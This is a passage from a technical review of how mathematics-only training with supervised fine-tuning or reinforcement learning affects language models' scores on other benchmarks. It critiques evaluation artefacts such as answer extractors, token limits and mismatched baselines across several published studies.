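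These comparisons are rough because Yang and colleagues took the single-domain scores from the training log and the two-stage scores from a separate final evaluation. The model trained only on mathematics scored 66.3% on MATH500 in the log and 82.8% in the final evaluation. Yang and colleagues don't report final GPQA scores for that model or for the base model. Those two scores, along with the share of readable answers, would help to show whether mathematics training had taught the model any science or made it forget any.

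### How a test can underrate a base model

On a test that gives no credit for unreadable answers, a model's score is the share of questions with a readable answer, multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a base model gives readable answers to half the questions and gets 40% of those right, for a score of 20%. After mathematics training, it gives readable answers to 95% of the questions but gets only 35% of those right. Its score rises to 33% even though its readable answers have become less accurate. Four features of an evaluation can lower a base model's score by reducing its share of readable answers.

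The first is the prompt. A base model given only a question might write another question instead of an answer, so researchers often place the question in a template, a fixed text that marks it as something to answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that base models from the Llama and DeepSeek families answered more often with a suitable template. Researchers can also put a few solved questions in the prompt to show the model the expected form without changing its parameters. The next table compares GPQA scores for the same base models from two sources. Ren and colleagues gave no solved examples and asked for a single letter inside `\boxed{}`, the command mathematicians use to frame a final answer. *Qwen3 Technical Report* used five solved examples.

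| Base model | No examples (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 39.9 |

The five-example scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 198, the number of questions in GPQA-Diamond, so both columns evidently use that benchmark. Other settings may have differed, so the examples may not explain every gap between the columns. But five of the six models scored higher with examples, and the smallest model's score rose from almost zero to about chance.

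Token limits are the second problem. When Ren and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, its GPQA outputs averaged 25,700 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many of them were probably cut off. A limit can also make a trained model look worse than it is, because training on long reasoning makes answers longer. When Ren and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B on long mathematics solutions, its GPQA-Diamond score fell 17 points in the first 20 steps, from 26.9% to 9.6%, while its answers grew from 1,100 tokens to 30,600. By step 640 the answers had shrunk to 17,500 tokens and the score had reached 35.9%, nine points above where it started, so a study that stopped at step 20 would have reported a loss where longer training produced a gain.

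Third, a program called an answer extractor has to find the model's final answer in its text, and extractors look in different places. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and its successor, after reinforcement learning, put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes would mark the base model wrong. Lyu ran several extractors on the same set of outputs, the two models' answers to 500 school science questions. Reinforcement learning appeared to raise accuracy by 30.6 points with an extractor that read only boxes and by 1.0 point with one that also looked for letters in the text, but to lower it by 1.8 points with one that looked for a line beginning "Answer:".

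The fourth is thinking mode. Qwen3-8B scored 62.0% on GPQA-Diamond with thinking on and 39.3% with it off. If a researcher tested it with thinking on before mathematics training and off afterwards, the model's score could drop by about 23 points even if training had changed nothing. Testing with thinking off before training and on afterwards would hide a loss of the same size. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B also scored lower than Qwen3-8B-Base did with five examples, so a model from a later stage of training doesn't always have a higher baseline score.

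### Have low baselines inflated published gains?

In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores reported in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised scores. In most of the papers the reported starting scores were much too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than its starting model did in a proper test. One of the papers had reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so much of that gain probably came from something other than new mathematical skill.

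Chandak and colleagues compare a starting model's score from one evaluation with a trained model's score from another. This is a weakness, because a better evaluation might have raised both scores. They concede that it is not fully fair to compare a model tested without examples with one tested with them, but argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, it should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training. They also asked researchers to publish their trained models and individual outputs so that others could check the results.

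Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, avoided this weakness by testing models before and after training in one standard setup. The original evaluations had used token limits from 3,000 to 32,768. With the baseline corrected, the gains on mathematics were smaller. Reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant gain to distilled models. It improved base models more, though they often remained behind instruction-tuned ones.

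These studies tested models on mathematics, the task they had been trained on. Lyu carried out a similar check on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, using four pairs of 7B models from before and after reinforcement learning. With extractors copied from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. With an extractor that read answers both in boxes and in ordinary text, the gain on the same outputs was only 4.0 points, so 82% of the apparent gain came from where the models wrote their answers. The figure was 77% when other language models read a sample of the answers instead. A format effect that large would have made a real loss of ten points look like a gain of about eight.

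The 82% doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the extractors to tests that the extractors' makers don't use them for, so these models' published gains may be inflated by less. For a 32B model with a different training recipe, format explained only about 2% of the gain, with a wide margin of error. That base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked to.

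A more careful extractor cannot find an answer that the model never gave. In a pilot test on MMLU, Lyu's extractor found answers in 54.8% of a base model's outputs and 75.8% of its successor's. The score rose by 12.4 points, but accuracy among the answers it found barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.7%. Most of the gain came from giving an answer more often, which is useful but isn't evidence that the model learned more about MMLU's subjects.

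Later studies that Lyu cites disagree about how much of the gain remains after such corrections. After Wang and Heckel (2026) adapted every model, including the base models, to the format of each test, the gap between the base models and their fine-tuned versions largely disappeared. Two other studies from 2026 controlled the prompt format and found that part of the gain remained.

### Comparing methods at equal performance

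Even with a sound baseline, comparing two training methods can be misleading if one has taught the model more than the other. A method that barely changes the model will cause very little forgetting. Suppose method A raises a mathematics score from 60% to 65% and lowers a science score by one point, while method B raises the mathematics score to 85% and lowers the science score by four points. Method A may have caused less forgetting only because it taught the model less. A fairer test would compare method A's model with an earlier checkpoint from method B, saved when it also scored 65% in mathematics.

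Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, matched models this way to test whether unlearning, the deliberate removal of an ability, works differently after SFT and after RLVR. They trained SFT and RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 2,048 problems from GSM8K and required the two to score within three percentage points of each other on 256 held-out problems. The SFT model got 191 right and the RLVR model 188, a difference of 1.2 points, while the starting model had got 124. On harder problems from MATH, the two trained versions each got 122 out of 350 right. Later differences between them were therefore unlikely to come from a difference in mathematical skill.

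Zhou and colleagues started the RLVR run from the SFT model, so even with the match, they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RLVR, rather than SFT with RLVR. A study of forgetting should start both methods from the same checkpoint. Otherwise, any damage SFT has already done will count against RLVR too.

Matching models at a single mathematics score may also be insufficient. In the run by Ren and colleagues described above, the model scored 69.8% on MATH500 at step 80 and had lost 12.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. At step 640 it scored 84.7% on MATH500 and had gained nine points on GPQA-Diamond. A comparison between SFT and another method could therefore favour either one, depending on the mathematics score chosen. Plotting retention against mathematics performance throughout both runs avoids this problem.

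### A protocol for measuring forgetting

A careful test of forgetting after mathematics training could go as follows:

1. Choose the baseline to fit the question, and save the model at every stage. If science training comes before mathematics training, test the base model, the science-trained model and the final model.
2. Use separate practice questions to find a prompt that works well for each model, and include a version with solved examples. Then test every model with both its own best prompt and one common prompt. If a loss appears only with the common prompt, the model may still have the ability.
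3. Keep thinking mode and sampling settings the same, and allow enough tokens for nearly all answers to finish. Report the share that still reach the limit.
4. Save every output and report how often the extractor finds an answer, for the starting checkpoint as well as the trained model. Treat scores below chance as a warning that something is wrong with the answers or the extractor.
5. Score the saved outputs again with a second extractor that also reads answers outside the box, and read a sample of the outputs where the two disagree. Lyu recommends this second scoring because it needs no new training.
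6. Count the questions lost and gained, and give the uncertainty of the difference. Report accuracy on readable answers separately, but interpret it with care, because a model may finish only the easier questions.
7. When comparing methods, start them from the same checkpoint, save models throughout training, and compare those with equal mathematics scores at several levels.

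## Does training only on mathematics lower other scores?

Training a model only on mathematics can lower its other scores, and the losses are much larger after SFT than after reinforcement learning. Two research groups tested this by training copies of one base model with each method on nearly the same mathematics problems. Both found that SFT severely lowers scores on several tests, but they disagree about whether reinforcement learning weakens instruction-following and about which method helps more on graduate-level science questions.

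### One base model, two training methods

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO for 140 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, rewarding correct final answers and applying no KL penalty. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 512 problems, with up to about 16,000 tokens per answer.

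Huan and colleagues trained two other copies with SFT, using solutions to the same problems written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. One copy learned from solutions written in thinking mode, and the other from solutions written without it. Both runs made about one and a half passes through the problems, as the GRPO run did, but used a learning rate of 0.00005, fifty times that of the GRPO run.

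The tests outside mathematics included four that the study classed as reasoning: GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists). It classed another four as non-reasoning: CoQA, IFEval, MC-TACO (common sense about time) and HaluEval (spotting made-up information). Scores for GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and MATH500 are averages over three answers per question, and AIME scores are averages over ten. IFEval scores count each instruction separately, using strict marking.

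| Test | Base model (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT, thinking (%) | After SFT, no thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
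| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised all eight scores outside mathematics. GPQA-Diamond rose by 15.1 points and the non-reasoning average by 7.5, although well over half of the gain in that average came from CoQA, and the change on IFEval is too small to mean much. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also raised GPQA-Diamond, by 13.3 points with thinking and 6.1 without, but it lowered the non-reasoning average by 24.6 and 16.7 points respectively. Both SFT models also became worse at programming.

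The comparison with the thinking SFT model is reasonably fair because the two models ended up about equally good at mathematics, averaging 53.8% for the RL model and 49.8% for the SFT model over the study's four mathematics tests. So the RL model didn't keep its other abilities merely by learning less. The difference in learning rates is a bigger weakness, because SFT at a lower rate might have done less damage. This experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of larger updates.

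Some of the drop in scores may also come from how the tests score long reasoning. Huan and colleagues ran the same tests on the finished Qwen3-14B. With thinking off, it scored 90.5% on IFEval and 70.7% on HaluEval. With thinking on, it scored 42.9% and 5.5%, almost the same as the thinking SFT copy. Forgetting can't explain the difference between the two modes, because both use the same parameters.

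In one of the study's examples, the models had to repeat a request for a resignation email word for word, with nothing before it, and then write the email. The RL model did this. The SFT model began by thinking aloud, which already broke the rule, then repeated itself for thousands of tokens and stopped without writing the email. The response failed the user, but it is poor evidence that the model has lost the ability to write an email. Long reasoning can't fully explain the SFT model's low scores, though, because the copy trained without thinking did just as badly on IFEval and HaluEval.

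Huan and colleagues also measured how far each model had drifted from the base model. On MATH500 prompts, the KL divergence was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for the SFT copy without thinking. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.019 and 0.283 respectively, so reinforcement learning on mathematics had barely changed the model's behaviour on non-mathematical requests. A second measure, based on internal activations, fits the scores less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the shift was nearly the same for the RL model (36.9) and the SFT copy with thinking (38.2), although their average scores were 32 points apart.

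### The transferability index and the survey of released models

To compare models with different starting points, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the starting score to get a relative gain. They then average these gains over a group of tests and compare the result with the average for mathematics:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the group) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

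The index is positive if the other scores rose along with mathematics and negative if they fell. For the RL model, the relative gains on the non-reasoning tests were 1.82 for CoQA, 0.09 for MC-TACO, 0.01 for IFEval and 0.14 for HaluEval, an average of 0.52. The average gain for mathematics was 1.76, so the index is 29.3.

Most of that figure comes from CoQA, where the base model started at only 10%. The same thing happens with ACPBench in the reasoning group. The base model's 10.7% is very low for a multiple-choice test, and the rise to 65.4% counts as a relative gain of more than 500%. A later study measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench. Starting from that score instead would cut the RL model's index for the reasoning group from about 80 to about 14. (The study's printed average for the RL model on this group, 60.0%, is also too high. The four scores average 51.0%.)

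The index can also rank models in the wrong order, because it divides by the gain in mathematics. The SFT copy without thinking gained little in mathematics, so its index for the reasoning group was 741.5, about nine times the RL model's. On the non-reasoning tests, its index was −250.2, compared with −41.2 for the thinking copy, even though the thinking copy lost more points. The sign of the index is useful, but its size is hard to interpret without the underlying scores.

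Huan and colleagues applied the index in a survey of more than 20 released models. All nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index for non-reasoning tests, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. They concluded that the training method predicted transfer better than model size or family did.

Different starting checkpoints complicate the comparison between the two groups. All six RL models started from base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones, which had more instruction-following ability to lose. On IFEval, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B fell from its instruction-tuned starting model's 80.0% to 47.7%. SimpleRL-7B rose from its base model's 47.4% to 48.4%, finishing less than a percentage point above OpenThinker2-7B.

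One pair of models in the survey shares a baseline. Both General-Reasoner models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on questions from many subjects, including mathematics. The RL version rose from 69.2% to 72.0% on IFEval, while the SFT version fell to 31.7%. Different baselines therefore don't fully explain the difference between the methods, which also appears when the training data isn't purely mathematical.

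The survey also contains large losses after reinforcement learning, which tend to be hard to see in the group averages. SimpleRL-14B fell from 49.2% to 39.1% on GPQA-Diamond, but its index for the reasoning group was +59.9 because it improved so much at programming and planning. DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 18.7 points on GPQA-Diamond but lost 24.0 on IFEval, falling from 83.8% to 59.8%. That loss may be overstated, because it is odd for a base model to start above the instruction-tuned model of the same size, which scored 79.1%.

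### A second experiment, with a second model

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 48,000 problems from the same collection. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base again and added the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their GRPO run had the same learning rate, number of problems per step and number of answers per problem, but lasted 200 steps. For SFT, they made one and a half passes over 40,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, at the same higher learning rate as before.

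This study used 14 tests outside mathematics. The ones that the first study didn't use include CodeContests and DELTA (programming), ToolUse (calling an outside program in a set format), Science (scientific knowledge), and WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The table gives all 14, with one mathematics test for comparison.

| Test | Qwen, start | Qwen, RL | Qwen, SFT | Gemma, start | Gemma, RL | Gemma, SFT |
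|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| DELTA | 11.4 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| HEAD-QA | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
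| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 29.4 | 21.0 | 3.9 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

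After reinforcement learning, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests and got worse on six. It gained on GPQA-Diamond, planning and most of the programming tests, but lost 6.6 points on IFEval, 8.2 on ToolUse and about eight on each of the two safety tests. Gemma's scores moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's on eight tests. For example, Gemma lost a little on GPQA-Diamond and planning but gained 9.3 points on ToolUse.

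Both models declined on IFEval, HaluEval and the two safety tests. Gemma's losses there were all under two points, so they could be noise, though they are consistent with Qwen's. Gemma also learned very little mathematics, rising from 25.9% to 28.4% on AIME 2024, so its small losses don't show that it resists forgetting.

The two models differ in family and in how much prior training they had, so it is hard to say which difference matters. On ACPBench, Qwen rose from 54.3% to 66.1% and Gemma fell from 69.3% to 65.0%, which left them about a point apart. That would make sense if mathematics training taught Qwen, a base model, to answer questions properly, which Gemma could already do. Training a base version of Gemma on the same problems would help show whether family or prior training explains the results.

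The study gives two examples of very different losses. In one, a ToolUse prompt asks for five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made the single correct call to the outside program. After reinforcement learning, it still made the correct call but didn't stop there. It invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked the response wrong.

The other example is harder to attribute to format. The HaluEval prompt contains a question about whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* began first, a passage dating the former to the 1840s, and the wrong magazine as the proposed answer. The model has to say whether the proposed answer contains made-up information. The base model correctly replied "Yes" and the RL model replied "No". Both replies were in the required form, so the RL model made a mistake in judgement. Cheng and colleagues give one question as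 an example of each kind of loss, but don't say how many losses were of each kind.

SFT gave Qwen its best GPQA-Diamond score, 56.1%, and its best mathematics score, but ten of its 14 other scores fell, several of them almost to zero. All 14 of Gemma's fell. Fewer of Qwen's scores may have fallen partly because Qwen3-32B wrote the training solutions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a Qwen model can imitate another Qwen model with less disruption to its own ways of reasoning. They develop this idea in a mathematical model of how training selects among reasoning strategies.

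The scores of exactly 0.0% are a sign that the models failed for some reason other than lack of knowledge. HaluEval questions call for a "Yes" or "No", so even a model that knew nothing should get some right if it answered them. Cheng and colleagues tested the SFT models with thinking on and capped answers at 4,096 tokens for ToolUse, Science and the safety tests. Long reasoning could easily exceed that cap, but HaluEval's was much higher, so the limit alone can't explain its score of zero.

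HEAD-QA and MC-TACO are scored using the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. On these tests, SFT left Qwen's score unchanged or higher, while Gemma lost 4.9 and 9.1 points. Gemma's losses were far smaller than the drop on tests that require a written answer.

### Where the two experiments disagree

On GPQA-Diamond, the RL model scored 1.8 points higher than the thinking SFT model in the first study and 8.8 points lower in the second. The base model scored almost the same in both studies (42.6% and 42.4%), as did the thinking SFT model (55.9% and 56.1%), so the disagreement comes from the RL models, which scored 57.7% and 47.3%. A 1.8-point lead on 198 questions is well within the noise, but the 10.4-point gap between the RL models probably isn't.

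The first study's RL model also did better in mathematics, scoring 55.7% on AIME 2024. The second study's model scored 33.1%, although it was trained for 60 more steps. The first model could therefore have done better on GPQA-Diamond because it made fewer calculation errors.

More training would probably not have closed the gap. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to their model's progress over the first 200 steps, then continued to step 350 to test them. The curve that better predicted the later scores has no ceiling, but it would reach 55.7% on AIME 2024 only after more than 3,000 steps. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it suggests that the two runs differed in something other than length. The published settings are nearly identical, apart from a slightly different lower clipping limit (0.22 and 0.20), and show no obvious cause.

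The IFEval results are more puzzling, because the score rose by 0.8 points after reinforcement learning in the first study but fell by 6.6 in the second. With 541 prompts, the standard error of such a change is about three points at most, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. Learning more mathematics can't explain it either, because the model whose score fell had learned less. HaluEval scores also moved in opposite directions, rising by 5.0 points in one study and falling by 6.7 in the other from nearly identical starting scores.

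The extra 60 steps are one possible explanation. A model may keep its ability to follow instructions for a while and then start to lose it, because training does not reward it. IFEval scores from earlier in the second run would test this, but the published progress curves cover only mathematics, programming and planning. Another possibility is that the second RL model carried on writing after its IFEval answers, as it did in the axolotl example. The extra text could break rules about length or how a reply must end.

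Differences in testing affected some of the results. The two groups started from the same published model, but one measured it at 60.4% on MATH500 and the other at 75.5%. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 87.8% and 87.4%. The first study therefore reports more than twice the gain of the second, although the final scores were nearly equal. On ACPBench, the gains were 54.7 and 11.8 points, and the final scores were again less than a point apart. Testing both groups' trained models in the same way would show how much of the disagreement remains, and it would require no new training.

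Each group also appears to have trained only one model with each method. Reinforcement learning is partly random because the model learns from answers it samples, so another run with the same settings might cause more or less forgetting. Without repeated runs, a difference of a few points between the two studies is weak evidence about the method.

The results that both studies share are more reliable. In both, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B-Base's scores on GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and CoQA, while SFT sharply lowered its scores on LiveCodeBench, IFEval and HaluEval. The first study's claim that RL models generalise well beyond mathematics holds for this model on the reasoning tests, but it doesn't extend to Gemma and is still in doubt for instruction-following.

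### Narrow training on other subjects

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning on narrow subjects other than mathematics. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained three open models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a given change to a prompt would change their answer. They measured this skill on a scale where zero matches a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, and one is perfect.

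Training on a mixture of question types raised average skill from −0.007 to 0.092 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.080 to 0.127 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.108 to 0.120 for Qwen3-8B. Training on a single type sometimes raised skill on the other types and sometimes lowered it. When Qwen3-8B was trained only to recall how confident it had been, its average skill fell to 0.070. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) transferred worse, producing models that did badly on question types they hadn't been trained on, and reinforcement learning afterwards didn't fix this.

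These results concern closely related tasks, so they are limited evidence about forgetting in general. Zeng and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged, which restricts how much a model can change. Better formatting again accounted for some of the gain in raw scores, more than half for Llama and GPT-OSS but only 12% for Qwen.

Training on instruction-following seems to do little harm to other scores. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two models on instructions with several requirements each. A program checked simple requirements such as length and keywords, and a separate language model judged others, such as style. The share of IFEval prompts on which the models followed every instruction rose from 68.4% to 84.5% for Tülu 3 SFT and from 59.9% to 75.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

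The two models' other scores mostly held steady or rose. MMLU-Pro scores changed by half a point or less, and GSM8K scores rose by 4.6 points for one model and 3.0 for the other. The largest loss on the seven general tests was 1.4 points, on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues attribute these results to reinforcement learning, which they say strengthens patterns the model has already learned instead of teaching it new ones.

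The amount of training may matter as much. Peng and colleagues used a small KL penalty and stopped early, usually choosing a version of the model from the first 200 steps. At 32 instructions per step, that is at most 6,400 instructions, a sixteenth of the number of problems Cheng and colleagues used in their mathematics runs. The general tests also left out programming and safety, where the mathematics-trained Qwen model had some of its clearest gains and losses.

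## How far can scores fall, and is knowledge lost?

In the most severe case reported so far, two models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning scored almost zero on coding. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared three such models with Nemotron-1.5B, a distilled reasoning model from Nvidia that the paper describes as their common starting checkpoint. Three different groups trained the models, QuestA, JustRL and EntroPIC, which share their names with the training methods.

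| Model | MMLU-Pro (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, before training | 41.7 | 28.3 | 35.9 |
| QuestA | 30.0 | 0.00 | 13.1 |
| JustRL | 28.1 | 0.36 | 30.1 |
| EntroPIC | 48.2 | 40.9 | 38.9 |

The three models averaged 63.7%, 62.1% and 65.4% over nine mathematics tests, up from 52.0% for the starting checkpoint, so the differences in the table aren't due to one model learning far more mathematics than the others. Yang and colleagues, who work at Tencent and made the EntroPIC model, conclude that the other two methods overfitted to mathematics, and credit their own model's gains to how it controls entropy.

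### How EntroPIC controls entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = average of −ln(probability the model gave to each token it wrote)

If a model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, the entropy is 0.69 nats. At a split of 90 to 10 it is 0.33, and at 99 to 1 it is 0.06. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, so its answers to a problem tend to earn the same reward, and answers with equal rewards give GRPO no training signal.

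Rewarding an answer usually reduces entropy, because the model wrote the answer mostly from tokens it already considered likely. If a token with a probability of 90% appears in a correct answer and the update raises it to 95%, the entropy at that point falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If the answer is wrong and the update lowers the token to 80%, the entropy rises to 0.50. Rewarding a rare token can also raise entropy, but rare tokens make up little of what a model writes. When Yang and colleagues trained an 8B model with ordinary GRPO, its entropy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps and its scores then declined.

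EntroPIC sets a target for the entropy and calculates a correction at every step:

αₜ = K_p × (Hₜ − H_target) + K_i × (sum of H − H_target over all earlier steps)

The first term responds to the current error, and the second builds up if the entropy stays too high or too low for a long time. Yang and colleagues set K_p to 1 and K_i to 0.01. They then multiply the update for tokens with a probability above 0.95 by 1 + α in rewarded answers and by 1 − α in penalised ones. All other tokens keep their normal weight.

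For the Nemotron model, the target entropy was 0.4. If the entropy is 0.3 and has been 0.1 too low for the past 100 steps, α is 1 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −0.2. Likely tokens in rewarded answers then get 0.8 times their usual weight, and those in penalised answers get 1.2 times. Both changes push the entropy back up. One passage in the paper's appendix describes α as moving the other way, but the formula and the published code agree with this example. Yang and colleagues adjust only the likely tokens because changing the weights of unlikely ones can move the entropy abruptly.

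The method keeps entropy near its target, but the evidence that this protects other abilities is weak. Yang and colleagues ran an experiment much better suited to testing that idea, training the same 8B model on the same data with and without entropy control. The model averaged 58.7% on mathematics with control and 55.2% without it. They report only mathematics scores for this pair, so an obvious next step would be to test both versions on GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

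The entropy explanation also fits JustRL poorly. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) used a looser upper clipping limit, a standard way to prevent entropy collapse. They tracked the entropy of a sister model trained with the same recipe from a different checkpoint. In the later steps it moved between 1.0 and 1.6 with no lasting decline, well above EntroPIC's target of 0.4. Unless the Nemotron version behaved very differently, low entropy is unlikely to be the reason it scored 0.36% on coding.

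### Did the three models start from the same checkpoint?

The three groups used different problems and settings, so entropy control was only one of many differences between their models.

| | QuestA | JustRL | EntroPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint named in the paper | OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B |
| Training problems | Hardest part of OpenR1-Math, with hints | DAPO-Math-17k | Polaris |
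| Problems per step | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Answers per problem | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Longest answer (tokens) | 24,000 | about 15,000 | 32,768 |
| KL penalty | None | None | None |

*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the most unusual data. It chose problems that the model almost never solved and added the first half of a written solution to each prompt. Once progress stopped, it cut the hint to the first quarter of the solution. None of the three groups used a KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain why their results differ.

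A more serious problem is in the first row of the table, where Yang and colleagues name a different starting checkpoint from the other two groups. The scores suggest that the checkpoints did differ. The name could still be a slip, because the paper they cite for their model is about building mathematical reasoning models with a dataset called OpenMathReasoning.

On AIME 2024, Yang and colleagues measured QuestA at 72.5% and JustRL at 69.6%, within a point of He and colleagues' 71.6% and 69.7%. But Yang and colleagues measured the starting checkpoint at only 51.7%, while He and colleagues found 58.8% and Li and colleagues 61.8%. On BRUMO, another mathematics competition, the groups' scores for the trained models agree to within 2.5 points, but their scores for the starting checkpoint are 49.6%, 61.7% and 58.2%. With 32 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, random variation in the answers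 gives the difference between two scores a standard error of at most 2.3 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gaps in the starting checkpoint's scores.

If the checkpoints were different, QuestA and JustRL did not start from 28.3% on LiveCodeBench and 35.9% on GPQA. OpenMath-Nemotron, a model specialised in mathematics, may have been very poor at coding before reinforcement learning began. Supervised training on large mathematics datasets can reduce other abilities that much. OpenMath2 8B lost more than any other model in the survey by Harmon and colleagues. The collapse that Yang and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning could then have happened earlier in training.

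Testing both Nemotron checkpoints on the three benchmarks would settle this without new training. The main results in the other two papers don't help because they compare models only on mathematics tests, five in Li and colleagues' paper and nine in He and colleagues'. The only scores outside mathematics come from the makers of the best-scoring model. They don't give the prompts or the answer extractor for these three tests, and they adapted their evaluation code from DeepScaleR, a project on mathematical reasoning.

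### Why 13.1% and 0.00% suggest a problem with the output

Even if the starting scores are right, two of the results are too low to measure knowledge. On 198 questions with four options each, random guessing would score between 19% and 31% about 95% of the time. QuestA's 13.1% is far below that range. Either the model chose wrong options more often than random guessing would or, more plausibly, many of its responses contained no answer that the scoring program could read, as with the base models that scored below chance.

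QuestA's score of 13.1% doesn't show how much knowledge it kept. It would get that score if it gave readable answers to 36% of the questions and 35.9% of those were right, matching the starting checkpoint's overall score. It would also get that score if it had lost all its ability and was guessing, but gave readable answers to 52% of the questions. Counting the readable answers would help distinguish these cases, and anyone with the saved outputs could do it in a few minutes.

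The other multiple-choice test also suggests a cause other than lost knowledge. QuestA lost more points than JustRL on GPQA (22.8 and 5.8), but JustRL lost more on MMLU-Pro (13.6 and 11.7). Both tests include a lot of science, so if the models had simply forgotten science, the one that forgot more should have lost more points on both. The reversal would make more sense if the models reacted differently to the tests' prompts or answer formats.

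JustRL's score of 0.36% on LiveCodeBench is equivalent to solving one problem out of about 280. A model that had lost some of its programming skill should still solve a few of the easier problems, so solving zero or one suggests that almost none of the responses contained a program that the tests could run. QuestA and JustRL were both trained on prompts that asked for the final answer in a box. JustRL trained for 3,440 steps, with 256 problems per step and eight answers per problem, or about seven million answers in total. After that much training, a model might box a number when the question asks for a program.

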